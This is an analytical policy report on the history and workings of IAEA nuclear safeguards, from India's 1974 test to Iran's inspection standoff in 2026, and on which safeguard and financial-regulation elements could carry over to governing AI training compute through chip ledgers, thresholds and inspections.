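In May 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use both peacefully, but neither was under IAEA safeguards. India called the test a peaceful explosion. The IAEA soon made new agreements more explicit, so that a buyer outside the treaty also had to promise not to use safeguarded material in any kind of nuclear explosive.

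The main suppliers began meeting in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, required safeguards on exported equipment and on the most sensitive technology. If a buyer copied an imported reprocessing or enrichment plant, it had to put the copy under safeguards. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. In a German sale to Brazil, the rule covered any plant that Brazil built within 20 years using essentially the same process. But a copy might go unnoticed unless the buyer reported it.

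The guidelines are political commitments, and suppliers found it hard to give up large contracts. South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant under American pressure. France cancelled a similar sale to Pakistan, but only after handing over the blueprints, and it had to compensate its own companies. West Germany kept its contract with Brazil for eight reactors and enrichment technology, although Brazil later abandoned the enrichment process and most of the reactors. The United States also promoted shared regional plants, where staff from several countries would watch one another, but no government wanted to build one.

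Safeguards that covered only imports left a serious gap, because a buyer could run an imported plant under inspection and use the skills its engineers gained there in a secret plant. Fischer cites reports that Brazil did this, using experience with uranium hexafluoride, the gas that most enrichment processes require, in an unsafeguarded centrifuge programme.

The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, whoever had supplied them. It also required the US government to renegotiate nearly all its existing cooperation agreements. Yugoslavia, which had bought an American reactor through the IAEA, sent a delegation to Vienna to protest. The IAEA was formally the supplier, but its director general could not get the US government to change the terms.

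Other suppliers did not have to follow American law. When the United States stopped sending fuel to India's Tarapur power station, France took over the supply in the early 1980s. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the American condition only in 1992, 14 years after the act and shortly after the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme. By the end of 1995 the condition affected just three likely buyers, India, Israel and Pakistan, because the others had already joined the NPT or its Latin American equivalent.

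The condition has not always held since then. In 2008 the group exempted India, at American urging, in exchange for safeguards only on India's civilian reactors. China has continued to build reactors in Pakistan and says that earlier contracts allow it. Both buyers had already tested nuclear weapons and had managed for years without most foreign suppliers.

### One safeguards cycle

The operator of a nuclear plant weighs and analyses the material and keeps records. The national authority collects these records and reports to the IAEA. It first submits a list of all the country's nuclear material and the designs of its plants. It then reports every inventory change, normally within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened, and sends a full balance after each physical stocktaking.

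For accounting purposes, each plant consists of one or more "material balance areas", zones where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. At the stocktaking, the operator calculates:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a factory starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 950 kg and has 545 kg left. It should have 550 kg, so 5 kg is unaccounted for. Some of it may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off. Inspectors compare the difference with the error they expect from the instruments, and investigate if the difference is too large.

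Material accounting works well for whole fuel rods, which inspectors can count like chips in a rack, but it is much harder for powders and liquids. In 1967 ten IAEA inspectors tested the method at a reprocessing plant in New York State and could not account for just under 0.3% of the material. At a large plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 0.3% would be 24 kg, enough for three bombs by the IAEA's measure. The agency therefore also relies on cameras, continuous monitoring and inspectors who stay at the plant.

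Inspectors compare the operator's books with the reports sent to the IAEA, count items, measure a random sample and send some material to a laboratory. They then close containers with numbered seals that show tampering. If the seal and container are intact at the next visit, inspectors can assume that the contents are unchanged and need not measure them again. Cameras cover areas that the operator has to keep using. The IAEA calls the result "continuity of knowledge". Once a seal breaks or a camera stops, inspectors have to measure the material again.

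Analysts in Vienna compare the inspection results with satellite images, trade data and other information. The agency then draws an annual conclusion about each state.

### How much material, and how quickly?

Two figures determine how often inspectors need to visit. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. A timeliness goal is how quickly the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of that amount, based on roughly how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts.

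| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

A state with separated plutonium might need only days or weeks to make bomb parts, so a yearly inspection would come too late. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, which gives inspectors more time. Critics have long argued that the safeguards thresholds for how much material is needed to make a bomb are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and modern designs can use less.

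Iran shows how the figures work in practice. Before the attacks of June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The number of significant quantities was:

440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

IAEA director general Rafael Grossi put the same figure more plainly, saying the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The stock belongs in the one-month category, and the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of the one-month goal in a July 2025 letter.

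### What the agency concludes each year

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other checks on the ground in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. The safeguards part of its regular budget has recently been around €160 million a year, close to what BIS spends on export controls for all goods. This is roughly €53,000 per check, including the laboratories, equipment and analysis behind it. Checks are spread very unevenly, since some states have no nuclear plants while those with enrichment or reprocessing need constant attention.

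The conclusions vary in strength. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) summarises those for 2024, when safeguards covered 190 states:

| Agreement | States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with an Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive, with an Additional Protocol | 61 | Declared material did; the search for undeclared material continues |
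| Comprehensive only | 31 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive, with an outdated exemption for small quantities | 15 | None |
| Particular items only (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 | Safeguarded items stayed in peaceful use |
| Voluntary (the five nuclear-weapon states) | 5 | Material in the selected facilities stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards lawfully |

An Additional Protocol gives inspectors wider access. Only 75 states received the IAEA's strongest conclusion, which also covers undeclared material. The 15 states without any conclusion probably pose little danger, since they have very little nuclear material. But the original version of their exemption prevents the IAEA from checking much. The board approved a stricter version in 2005. The IAEA told its members in 2025 that, after waiting almost two decades, it had stopped drawing conclusions for states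 that had not adopted the stricter version.

### Iraq and the limits of checking declarations

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. During the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. Iraq was also running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. The agency learned how large the programme was only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council ordered much more intrusive inspections.

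Safeguards had failed to detect Iraq's programme. The accounting had worked as designed, but it could show only that Iraq had not diverted the material it had declared. Inspectors had no routine right to enter the neighbouring buildings. The board could have authorised a special inspection, but it needed grounds for suspicion, and the agency made little use of satellite images or intelligence from member states at the time. Suppliers had also missed the programme, even though Iraq bought much of its equipment from companies in Western countries.

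The response was fairly quick by diplomatic standards. In the early 1990s the board confirmed its right to order special inspections and told states to submit designs before building a plant. Inspectors began wiping surfaces with cloths and analysing the dust, because microscopic particles in it can reveal past enrichment. States also agreed to report more of their nuclear exports and imports so the agency could notice suspicious purchases.

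In May 1997 the board approved the model Additional Protocol. States that adopt it also declare their uranium mines, their research on the nuclear fuel cycle and their manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit any building on a declared nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already there, so a building like those at Tuwaitha would be much harder to hide. They can also take samples elsewhere in the country.

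But each state decides whether to sign the protocol. By 2024 it was in force in 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements. The EU calls the protocol indispensable for credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material, which implies that the agency can't give this assurance for the other 45. Even with the protocol, inspectors need some clue about where to look.

### North Korea was caught and still built a bomb

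North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but put off its safeguards agreement until 1992. It first declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Within months, IAEA analysis of samples showed that it had probably separated plutonium several times and might have more than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites that seemed to hold waste from the undeclared work. This is the only time the IAEA has demanded a special inspection against a state's wishes.

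North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, which allows withdrawal after three months' notice. The IAEA's board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council. Beyond reporting a breach, the IAEA can do little except withdraw its technical help. Sanctions or force require the votes of the Council's members, and each of the five permanent members has a veto. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider and imposed no penalty.

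The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which suspended its plutonium production under a 1994 deal in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the shutdown. The deal collapsed in 2002 over American evidence of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

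The inspectors had reported the discrepancy 14 years before that test, so the failure on plutonium was in the response to their report. The United States and its allies feared a war in Korea, China opposed sanctions, and North Korea could leave the treaty with the knowledge it had gained as a member. The 1994 deal probably delayed the programme, because the plutonium plants stayed shut for eight years, but the delay lasted only as long as the deal.

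### Iran before the attacks

Both kinds of failure occurred in Iran. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that the government was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA later established that Iran had hidden nuclear work for 18 years. Inspectors had missed it, although Iran had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970.

The response to Iran was stronger than the response to North Korea, but inconsistent. The board found Iran in breach in 2005, and the Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its enrichment and accept closer monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran then exceeded the limits step by step, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.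 Inspectors could still measure the declared uranium but lost much of their ability to monitor centrifuge production.

In November 2024 the IAEA's board asked for a full assessment of possible undeclared material in Iran (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). On 12 June 2025, after receiving the assessment, the board again found Iran in breach, and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

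### Inspectors' access in 2025 and 2026

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the Israeli attacks began (IAEA, 2026). American forces struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June 2025, and the Israeli attacks lasted until 24 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium.

Inspectors regained only partial access. On 9 September 2025 Grossi signed an agreement with Iran's foreign minister in Cairo, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to his statement to the board (IAEA, 2025). They still could not reach the bombed sites or the enriched uranium. In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that, without reports and access, it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. Iran replied on 2 February that the attacks and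 continuing threats made normal safeguards impossible (IAEA, 2026).

The United States and Israel launched new strikes on Iran on 28 February. All inspections there stopped again that month, as Grossi told the IAEA board in June (IAEA, 2026). Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%.

An interim peace accord between the United States and Iran raised hopes in June. Grossi said the accord required Iran to admit inspectors, who would first check whether the old seals were intact and whether any material was missing. But Iran's deputy foreign minister had said two days earlier that there were no plans to let them in, according to Kelly's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). In November, Iran told the agency that it would not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening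 further attacks, the Associated Press reports in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran said it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed.

On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that the IAEA had been without continuity of knowledge for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Under the one-month goal, inspectors would have checked the uranium about 17 times in that time. The IAEA also still doesn't know exactly where to find an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran disclosed just before the war, or whether the plant contains nuclear material. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the attacks began.

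For 2025, the IAEA drew no conclusion about the declared material in Iran that it had been unable to verify, including the 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, as the four governments noted in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The agency was right not to vouch for material it could not see. War does not always prevent a conclusion. The IAEA reached one for Ukraine in the same year because inspectors could still work there, as the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, pointed out.

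The attacks clearly reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but whether they made a bomb less likely is disputed. Inspectors had regularly measured Iran's uranium stock until June 2025. The attacks ended those measurements and gave Iran an argument for keeping inspectors out. Iran now says that information about its sites could leak, and it has complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. A country that expects an attack has reason to fear that its enemies will use an accurate declaration to choose targets.

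### The 2026 review conference

NPT members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. The eleventh conference, held in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 with diplomats from 130 states, ended without an agreed document. It was the third in a row to fail, after those in 2015 and 2022.

The most visible dispute was over the statement in the eight-page draft that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping it, according to diplomats cited in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran refused to be singled out and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the draft forward because he saw there was no consensus.

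Goodman (2026) observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that a single regional issue blocked each of the three conferences: the Middle East in 2015, Ukraine in 2022 and now Iran. He argues that review conferences can't ignore such issues but should not focus on them. That approach might produce a document, but the dispute over Iran may not have been the only obstacle, since Viet said there were difficulties with more than one section. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

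The immediate legal effect was small because members had made the treaty permanent in 1995, and each state's safeguards agreement is a separate contract with the IAEA that does not depend on a conference document. But the conference works by consensus, so any member, including one accused of a breach, can block a collective response.

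## Which elements carry over to training compute?

Governments could borrow eight elements from financial regulation and nuclear safeguards to govern training compute. A national ledger and supervision through the parent company need the fewest changes. Five others would work only if altered. The nuclear approach to undeclared sites fails for all but the largest data centres.

| Element | Precedent | Verdict | Main reason |
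|---|---|---|---|
| National ledger open to outside audit | Nuclear material accounts | Transferable | Chips are separate items that inspectors can count |
| One accounting unit | Kilograms of nuclear material | Transferable with changes | FLOP, TPP and megawatts convert only under assumptions |
| Conditional supply | Sales of reactors and fuel | Transferable with changes | It influences importers but not the main supplier |
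| Peer review | FATF and the Basel Committee | Transferable with changes | FATF's six-year cycle is too slow |
| Public listing of weak jurisdictions | FATF's grey list | Transferable with changes | A listing needs a penalty, which banks supply in finance |
| Duties on intermediaries | Banks' customer checks | Transferable with changes | Companies that own their chips need no provider |
| Supervision through the parent company | Home supervision of banks | Transferable | One government can add up a group's compute |
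| Inspections of undeclared sites | The IAEA's Additional Protocol | Not transferable below about 10 megawatts | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |

### How chips and models differ from uranium

Writers often compare AI chips with uranium because both are physical, costly and hard to make. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews these comparisons and describes Baker's argument that verifying AI could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control if inspectors focused on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance. It also notes that chips give off no radiation and that nothing in the nuclear field resembles the release of a trained model's weights.

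Radiation can reveal nuclear material at a border, and dust in a building can show that uranium was enriched there years earlier. But a crate of AI chips looks like any other crate of electronics, and nobody can tell from a chip alone what it computed last month. Inspectors of training compute therefore depend more than nuclear inspectors on records made at the time.

The small number of owners helps inspectors. Five American companies hold about 71% of the world's AI compute, so a ledger that began with them would quickly cover most of it. But an agreement also has to account for the other 29%, which in a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents is more than 4 million, enough for over 200 clusters of 20,000.

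Plutonium stays usable for thousands of years, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a cluster that can handle today's largest run will supply only 1/125 of the compute used in the largest run three years from now. But better algorithms may also cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, so in three years the same cluster could train a model that would take 27 times as much compute to train today. Ageing chips therefore matter less in a race to the frontier but become more of a problem for an agreement meant to keep a particular ability out of reach.

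The largest difference is that diverted plutonium is still an object that inspectors can find, weigh and remove, whereas a trained model is a file. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the top open models are about one terabyte, which takes 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second. Training also creates many copies, because developers keep the weights on different machines and save them at regular intervals. A developer that deletes a model therefore can't prove that no copy survives, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A model that needed 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Ansari mentions that inspectors have a small advantage with files of several terabytes, which are somewhat easier to notice being transferred out than smaller ones.

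Detection has to come earlier than in the nuclear system. The IAEA's one-month goal for plutonium gives governments a chance to act before a state has finished a bomb. Ten thousand H100s at 40% of peak speed reach 10^24 FLOP in three days and 10^25 in 29, so a monthly visit could come too late to stop a run from reaching either limit. Governments could still punish the developer and monitor the chips that might run the model, but they could not undo the training. An agreement that prohibits large runs therefore needs advance approval or continuous monitoring.

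### Can three layers share one unit?

Nuclear operators, national authorities and IAEA inspectors all measure plutonium in kilograms, so they can compare a factory's records with the agency's, and both with the 8 kilograms that count as a significant quantity. AI rules lack a common unit. The EU and the American states use FLOP, which accumulate only during a training run. Export rules use TPP, which describes chips before they are used. Satellites find cooling equipment, which indicates a site's power in megawatts.

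The conversion starts with one chip. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives about 15,800 TPP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* implies the same figure, since it equates a quota of 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The threshold in the November export rule is therefore:

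12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is slightly more than the 750 that a rounded speed gives. To get from chips to FLOP, suppose that each chip does useful work at 40% of its peak speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP per chip

For electricity, Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100s with 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip. These assumptions put the main thresholds on a single scale:

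| Rule or limit | H100s | TPP | FLOP in 100 days | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | 290 | 4.6 million | 10^24 | 0.3 |
| November export rule | 760 | 12 million | 2.6 × 10^24 | 0.8 |
| EU threshold | 2,900 | 46 million | 10^25 | 2.9 |
| Approximate limit of satellite detection | 10,000 | 158 million | 3.4 × 10^25 | 10 |
| California and New York thresholds | 29,000 | 460 million | 10^26 | 29 |

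The thresholds do not fit together well. A site that can pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days can use less than a third of the power at which satellites reliably find sites. A site that only just exceeds the export threshold would need about 385 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. BIS would therefore hear about a Chinese tenant long before the European Commission heard about a training run, but if the tenant came from a friendly country, both agencies might hear nothing.

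All these equivalents change with the length of the run. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to last about nine months by around 2027. Reaching the EU's threshold takes about 1,100 chips over 270 days, compared with 2,900 over 100 days. In 270 days, the 10,000-chip site performs 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the American state thresholds. A regulator that assumed 100-day runs would look for sites nearly three times as large as a 270-day run needs.

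An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic can roughly double a cluster's FLOP. The chip's TPP stays the same, because TPP multiplies speed by bit length. FLOP, the unit in the AI laws, therefore can't be converted to TPP, the unit in the export rules, at a fixed rate, even for a single chip. The relationship between power and FLOP also changes, because newer chips tend to do more operations per watt. If efficiency doubled, a site just below 10 megawatts could perform 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

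Estimates of how many chips a training run needs depend on the assumptions behind them. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 FLOP would require around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. With the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, about 38,000 would be enough. Their figure would follow from a peak of about 630 trillion. If two governments made different assumptions of this kind, they could disagree about whether a site was able to break an agreement, even if both counted its chips correctly.

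Proposals for international agreements vary even more. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four that would prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A 100-day run would need about 290 chips to reach the lowest limit and 290,000 to reach the highest. Two of the four also limit the speed of a cluster. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^27 FLOP and clusters faster than 10^19 operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s. A cluster at that speed limit would take about eight years to reach the FLOP limit, so in practice the speed limit would restrict training more.

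The chip is the closest equivalent of the kilogram. Each ledger entry could give a chip's type, serial number, location and hours of use, and an agreed table could convert the entries into H100-equivalents, TPP and maximum FLOP. Every layer could then use the same records while keeping its own threshold. Negotiators would have to agree on the speed of each type of chip in each number format, and add new types as they came on sale.

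Chip-hours also avoid some arguments about what belongs in a training total. For example, some models use only part of their parameters for each word, so people can disagree about which compute to count. Ansari cites Casper and colleagues, who propose seven principles for compute accounting but concede that technical ambiguities leave loopholes. A count of chip-hours gives an upper bound on training compute without settling these questions. But it also includes all the other work the chips did, so a developer who had kept within a FLOP limit might need to open its job records to prove it.

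### A national ledger and its reviewers

In the nuclear system, operators keep accounting records, a national authority collects them, and IAEA inspectors check them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several systems of governance, finds that the nuclear system divides authority between national and international bodies more clearly than any of the others. The international body handles verification and reporting, and national bodies regulate and protect the plants.

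This division would suit chips. A national regulator could see a developer's job records and keep them confidential, while outside auditors sampled serial numbers and checked that the totals agreed. In one respect the task is easier than nuclear accounting, because chips don't get stuck in pipes as nuclear material can. But serial numbers are easy to swap, so the ledger would benefit from an identifier that nobody can remove. Ansari describes one possibility, the physical unclonable function, which uses tiny random manufacturing differences as a chip's fingerprint. Researchers still have to establish whether this is secure and practical enough.

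The opening inventory would be the hardest part. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips and might refuse to declare those in military data centres. North Korea's first nuclear declaration shows why this step matters, because inspectors were able to take samples that contradicted it. Evidence against a false chip declaration would have to come from factory output, sales records or informants.

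A ledger of training runs would also require the operator to give inspectors a fingerprint of each job's record as the job runs. Inspectors would need this because they can't remeasure last month's computation, whereas they can reweigh plutonium if they doubt a balance.

Peer reviewers would then assess the authority that runs the ledger. They could check whether it knows where the country's large clusters are, compares developers' reports with providers' bills, and has ever punished a false report. FATF's practice of grading laws and results separately would be worth copying, because a country can pass a good reporting law and never use it. Trager and colleagues modelled their certification plan partly on FATF.

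Peer reviews would have to be more frequent than FATF's, whose current round should take about six years. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, they would be 25 times larger after two years and about 15,600 times larger after six, though that growth probably can't continue for so long. The Basel Committee's practice of tracking which rules each member has adopted suggests a solution, with a short check of laws and figures every year and a full visit less often. Peer review would still be weak between the United States and China, because reviewers can judge whether a regulator is competent but can't show that its government isn't hiding a data centre.

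### Conditions on supply and public lists

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Klein and Patrick, who examined the NPT's conditional access to nuclear technology as a model for AI. The US set similar conditions for chips in its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let a middle-tier country double its quota to 1.58 billion TPP by making certain commitments to the US government, according to Perkins Coie. BIS has since removed the quotas, but they show that a supplier can reward commitments by increasing access in steps, rather than only selling or refusing to sell.

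The January 2026 licensing policy for chips like the H200 goes further by placing duties on Chinese companies. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the company receiving the chips must check its own customers, including those who rent computing power remotely. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the applicant must send BIS a description of these checks and a list of intended remote users in certain countries, including China. A supplier country can thus create a know-your-customer rule inside a rival's territory, but a written description of the checks is poor evidence that the Chinese company carries them out.

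Because chips have a short life, a buyer who wants to stay near the frontier has to return every few years, and suppliers can set conditions each time. Before conditional supply can support an international agreement, the conditions have to last after delivery, and an international standard has to replace one supplier's judgement of who meets them. Even with both changes, the main supplier would remain outside its own conditions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds a similar weakness in the nuclear system, where the five permanent members of the Security Council keep weapons that they forbid to others. States without nuclear weapons have consistently contested this.

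BIS named five countries in November because of the risk of diversion, so a public list of weak jurisdictions already exists, although it is unilateral. A licence requirement is more direct than FATF's grey list and easier to adjust, because the supplying country can exempt some buyers or set a cap. But FATF publishes numerical tests for its list and a procedure for leaving it, while Malaysia, one of the five countries, has no comparable way to find out how to get off the American list.

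An international list would therefore need published criteria, a route off the list and an agreed penalty. Without the penalty, the list might do harm, because developers could use it to find countries that don't check who rents their chips. The penalty would have little effect on a country that makes its own chips.

### Cloud providers and parent companies

Cloud providers can check their customers much as banks do, but Ansari points out that computing on a company's own premises passes through no intermediary. Barnett suggests that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to rent from large cloud companies. Many owners would then become cloud customers, and the chips would stay where inspectors could monitor them. But the policy would also give more business to companies that already dominate the market, and the largest owners would still have no independent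 provider to check them, so they would need outside auditors.

The duty is also harder to apply after training. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that checks on training involve large, identifiable customers with long jobs, whereas a provider running finished models receives huge numbers of small requests, many from other programs. If a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model without a provider.

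Supervision through the parent company carries over more easily, because no single provider can see all of a run that a developer has divided among eight countries, just as no single host country could see all of BCCI. The developer's home government could require one statement of all the compute that the group owns or rents anywhere. In the eight-country example, each provider would record about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold, while the group's statement would show 6.8 × 10^25. Each host government could then check its part of the statement against the local provider's records.

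Export law already uses a definition of a corporate group that could carry over to training compute. The November rule determines a company's nationality by its ultimate parent, and a regulator could use the same test to decide which companies' compute to add together. Host countries would also need the power to turn away a group whose home government does not supervise all of it. Bank supervisors gained this power after BCCI collapsed.

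A developer could still hide part of a run behind a company with no visible ownership link. Companies will also organise their operations around how the rule adds up computing. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to customers with Chinese parent companies from the rest, which is lawful.

### Inspecting sites that nobody declared

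International law offers several models for a right to enter undeclared sites. The Additional Protocol gives IAEA inspectors access beyond declared material. Ansari also points to the chemical weapons treaty, which has "challenge inspections" as well as routine ones. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. An AI treaty could copy these rights if governments agreed to them.

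The evidence inspectors use to decide where to go is much harder to reproduce for training compute. A 2,900-chip site would be hard to find even if nobody was hiding it, so a treaty that limited training runs to 10^25 FLOP would prohibit runs that its inspectors could not reliably detect.

Late arrival would also hamper inspectors more than it does in the nuclear system, because a data centre's owner can take the chips away by lorry, leaving only the building and its cooling equipment. Inspectors could use satellite images, electricity data and sales records instead of dust samples at large sites. For small ones, governments would have to rely on informants and on the ledger being complete.

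### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, or 29,000 H100s for 100 days:

| Yearly reduction | Chips after one year | Chips after two years | Time until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 9,800 | 3,300 | About 1 year |
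| Factor of 60 | 490 | 8 | About 3 months |

At the lower rate, inspectors have about a year before the site needed is too small for satellites to find reliably. At the higher rate, the threshold would be almost useless before a government could finish consulting on it. The true rate probably varies by ability, and the range is so wide that any fixed schedule for lowering a threshold would be a guess.

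New data from OpenAI may point to faster progress, though the cause is uncertain. The data concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure the result as a loss, based on the probability p that the model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next:

loss = −average of ln(p)

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower perplexity means better predictions. It fell by about 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

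Loss can fall because a developer uses more compute or because it uses compute better, and only the second weakens a threshold set in FLOP. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers the ordinary explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at the same time as it moved to larger runs. If that is right, the jump may not recur, and part of it came from larger runs that a threshold would catch.

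Distillation, in which a large "teacher" model helps to train a smaller one, weakens a threshold most when the duty it triggers begins late. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would miss an unreleased teacher, whereas a rule on training runs would catch it if the regulator had the records. That rule would still miss a developer who uses somebody else's model as the teacher. Ansari also reports that fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is less than 10^24 FLOP, which 290 chips could perform in 100 days. Scher and colleagues would therefore set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training, but 29 chips could reach that limit in the same time, and satellites would not find so few.

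Developers can also improve a model after pretraining. Reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers, and inference-time compute lets it work longer on each question. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

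A training compute threshold can count reinforcement learning, which is part of training, but not the compute used later to run the model for users. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari surveys the thresholds in the EU's rules, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code, and finds that none imposes a duty tied to inference. As an illustration rather than a measured result, he suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts. If these figures were right, the training cluster would shrink from 29,000 chips to 290, though using the ability widely could still take a large data centre. That data centre would be visible, but current thresholds give a regulator no reason to ask what it is running.

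Distributed training splits the same total compute across smaller sites. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days could use ten sites of 2,900 chips, each well below the satellite limit, or 39 sites of about 750, each below the export threshold. BIS would count linked sites together, but only when enforcing its rule on Chinese and other restricted customers. Ansari gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model whose scattered machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic between sites harder to recognise. Because each site has to hold a large amount of data to take part, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, and lowering the permitted cluster size if that isn't enough.

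### What periodic revision can repair

Regular revision can correct for algorithmic progress when the rate of progress is steady and known. If the compute needed for an ability falls to a third each year, a threshold that was right in January will be three times too high by the following January. A regulator can allow for this by starting at a third of the correct figure. If the regulator revises the threshold only every two years, it will become nine times too high. If the compute needed falls to a sixtieth each year, even annual revision lets the threshold become 60 times too high.

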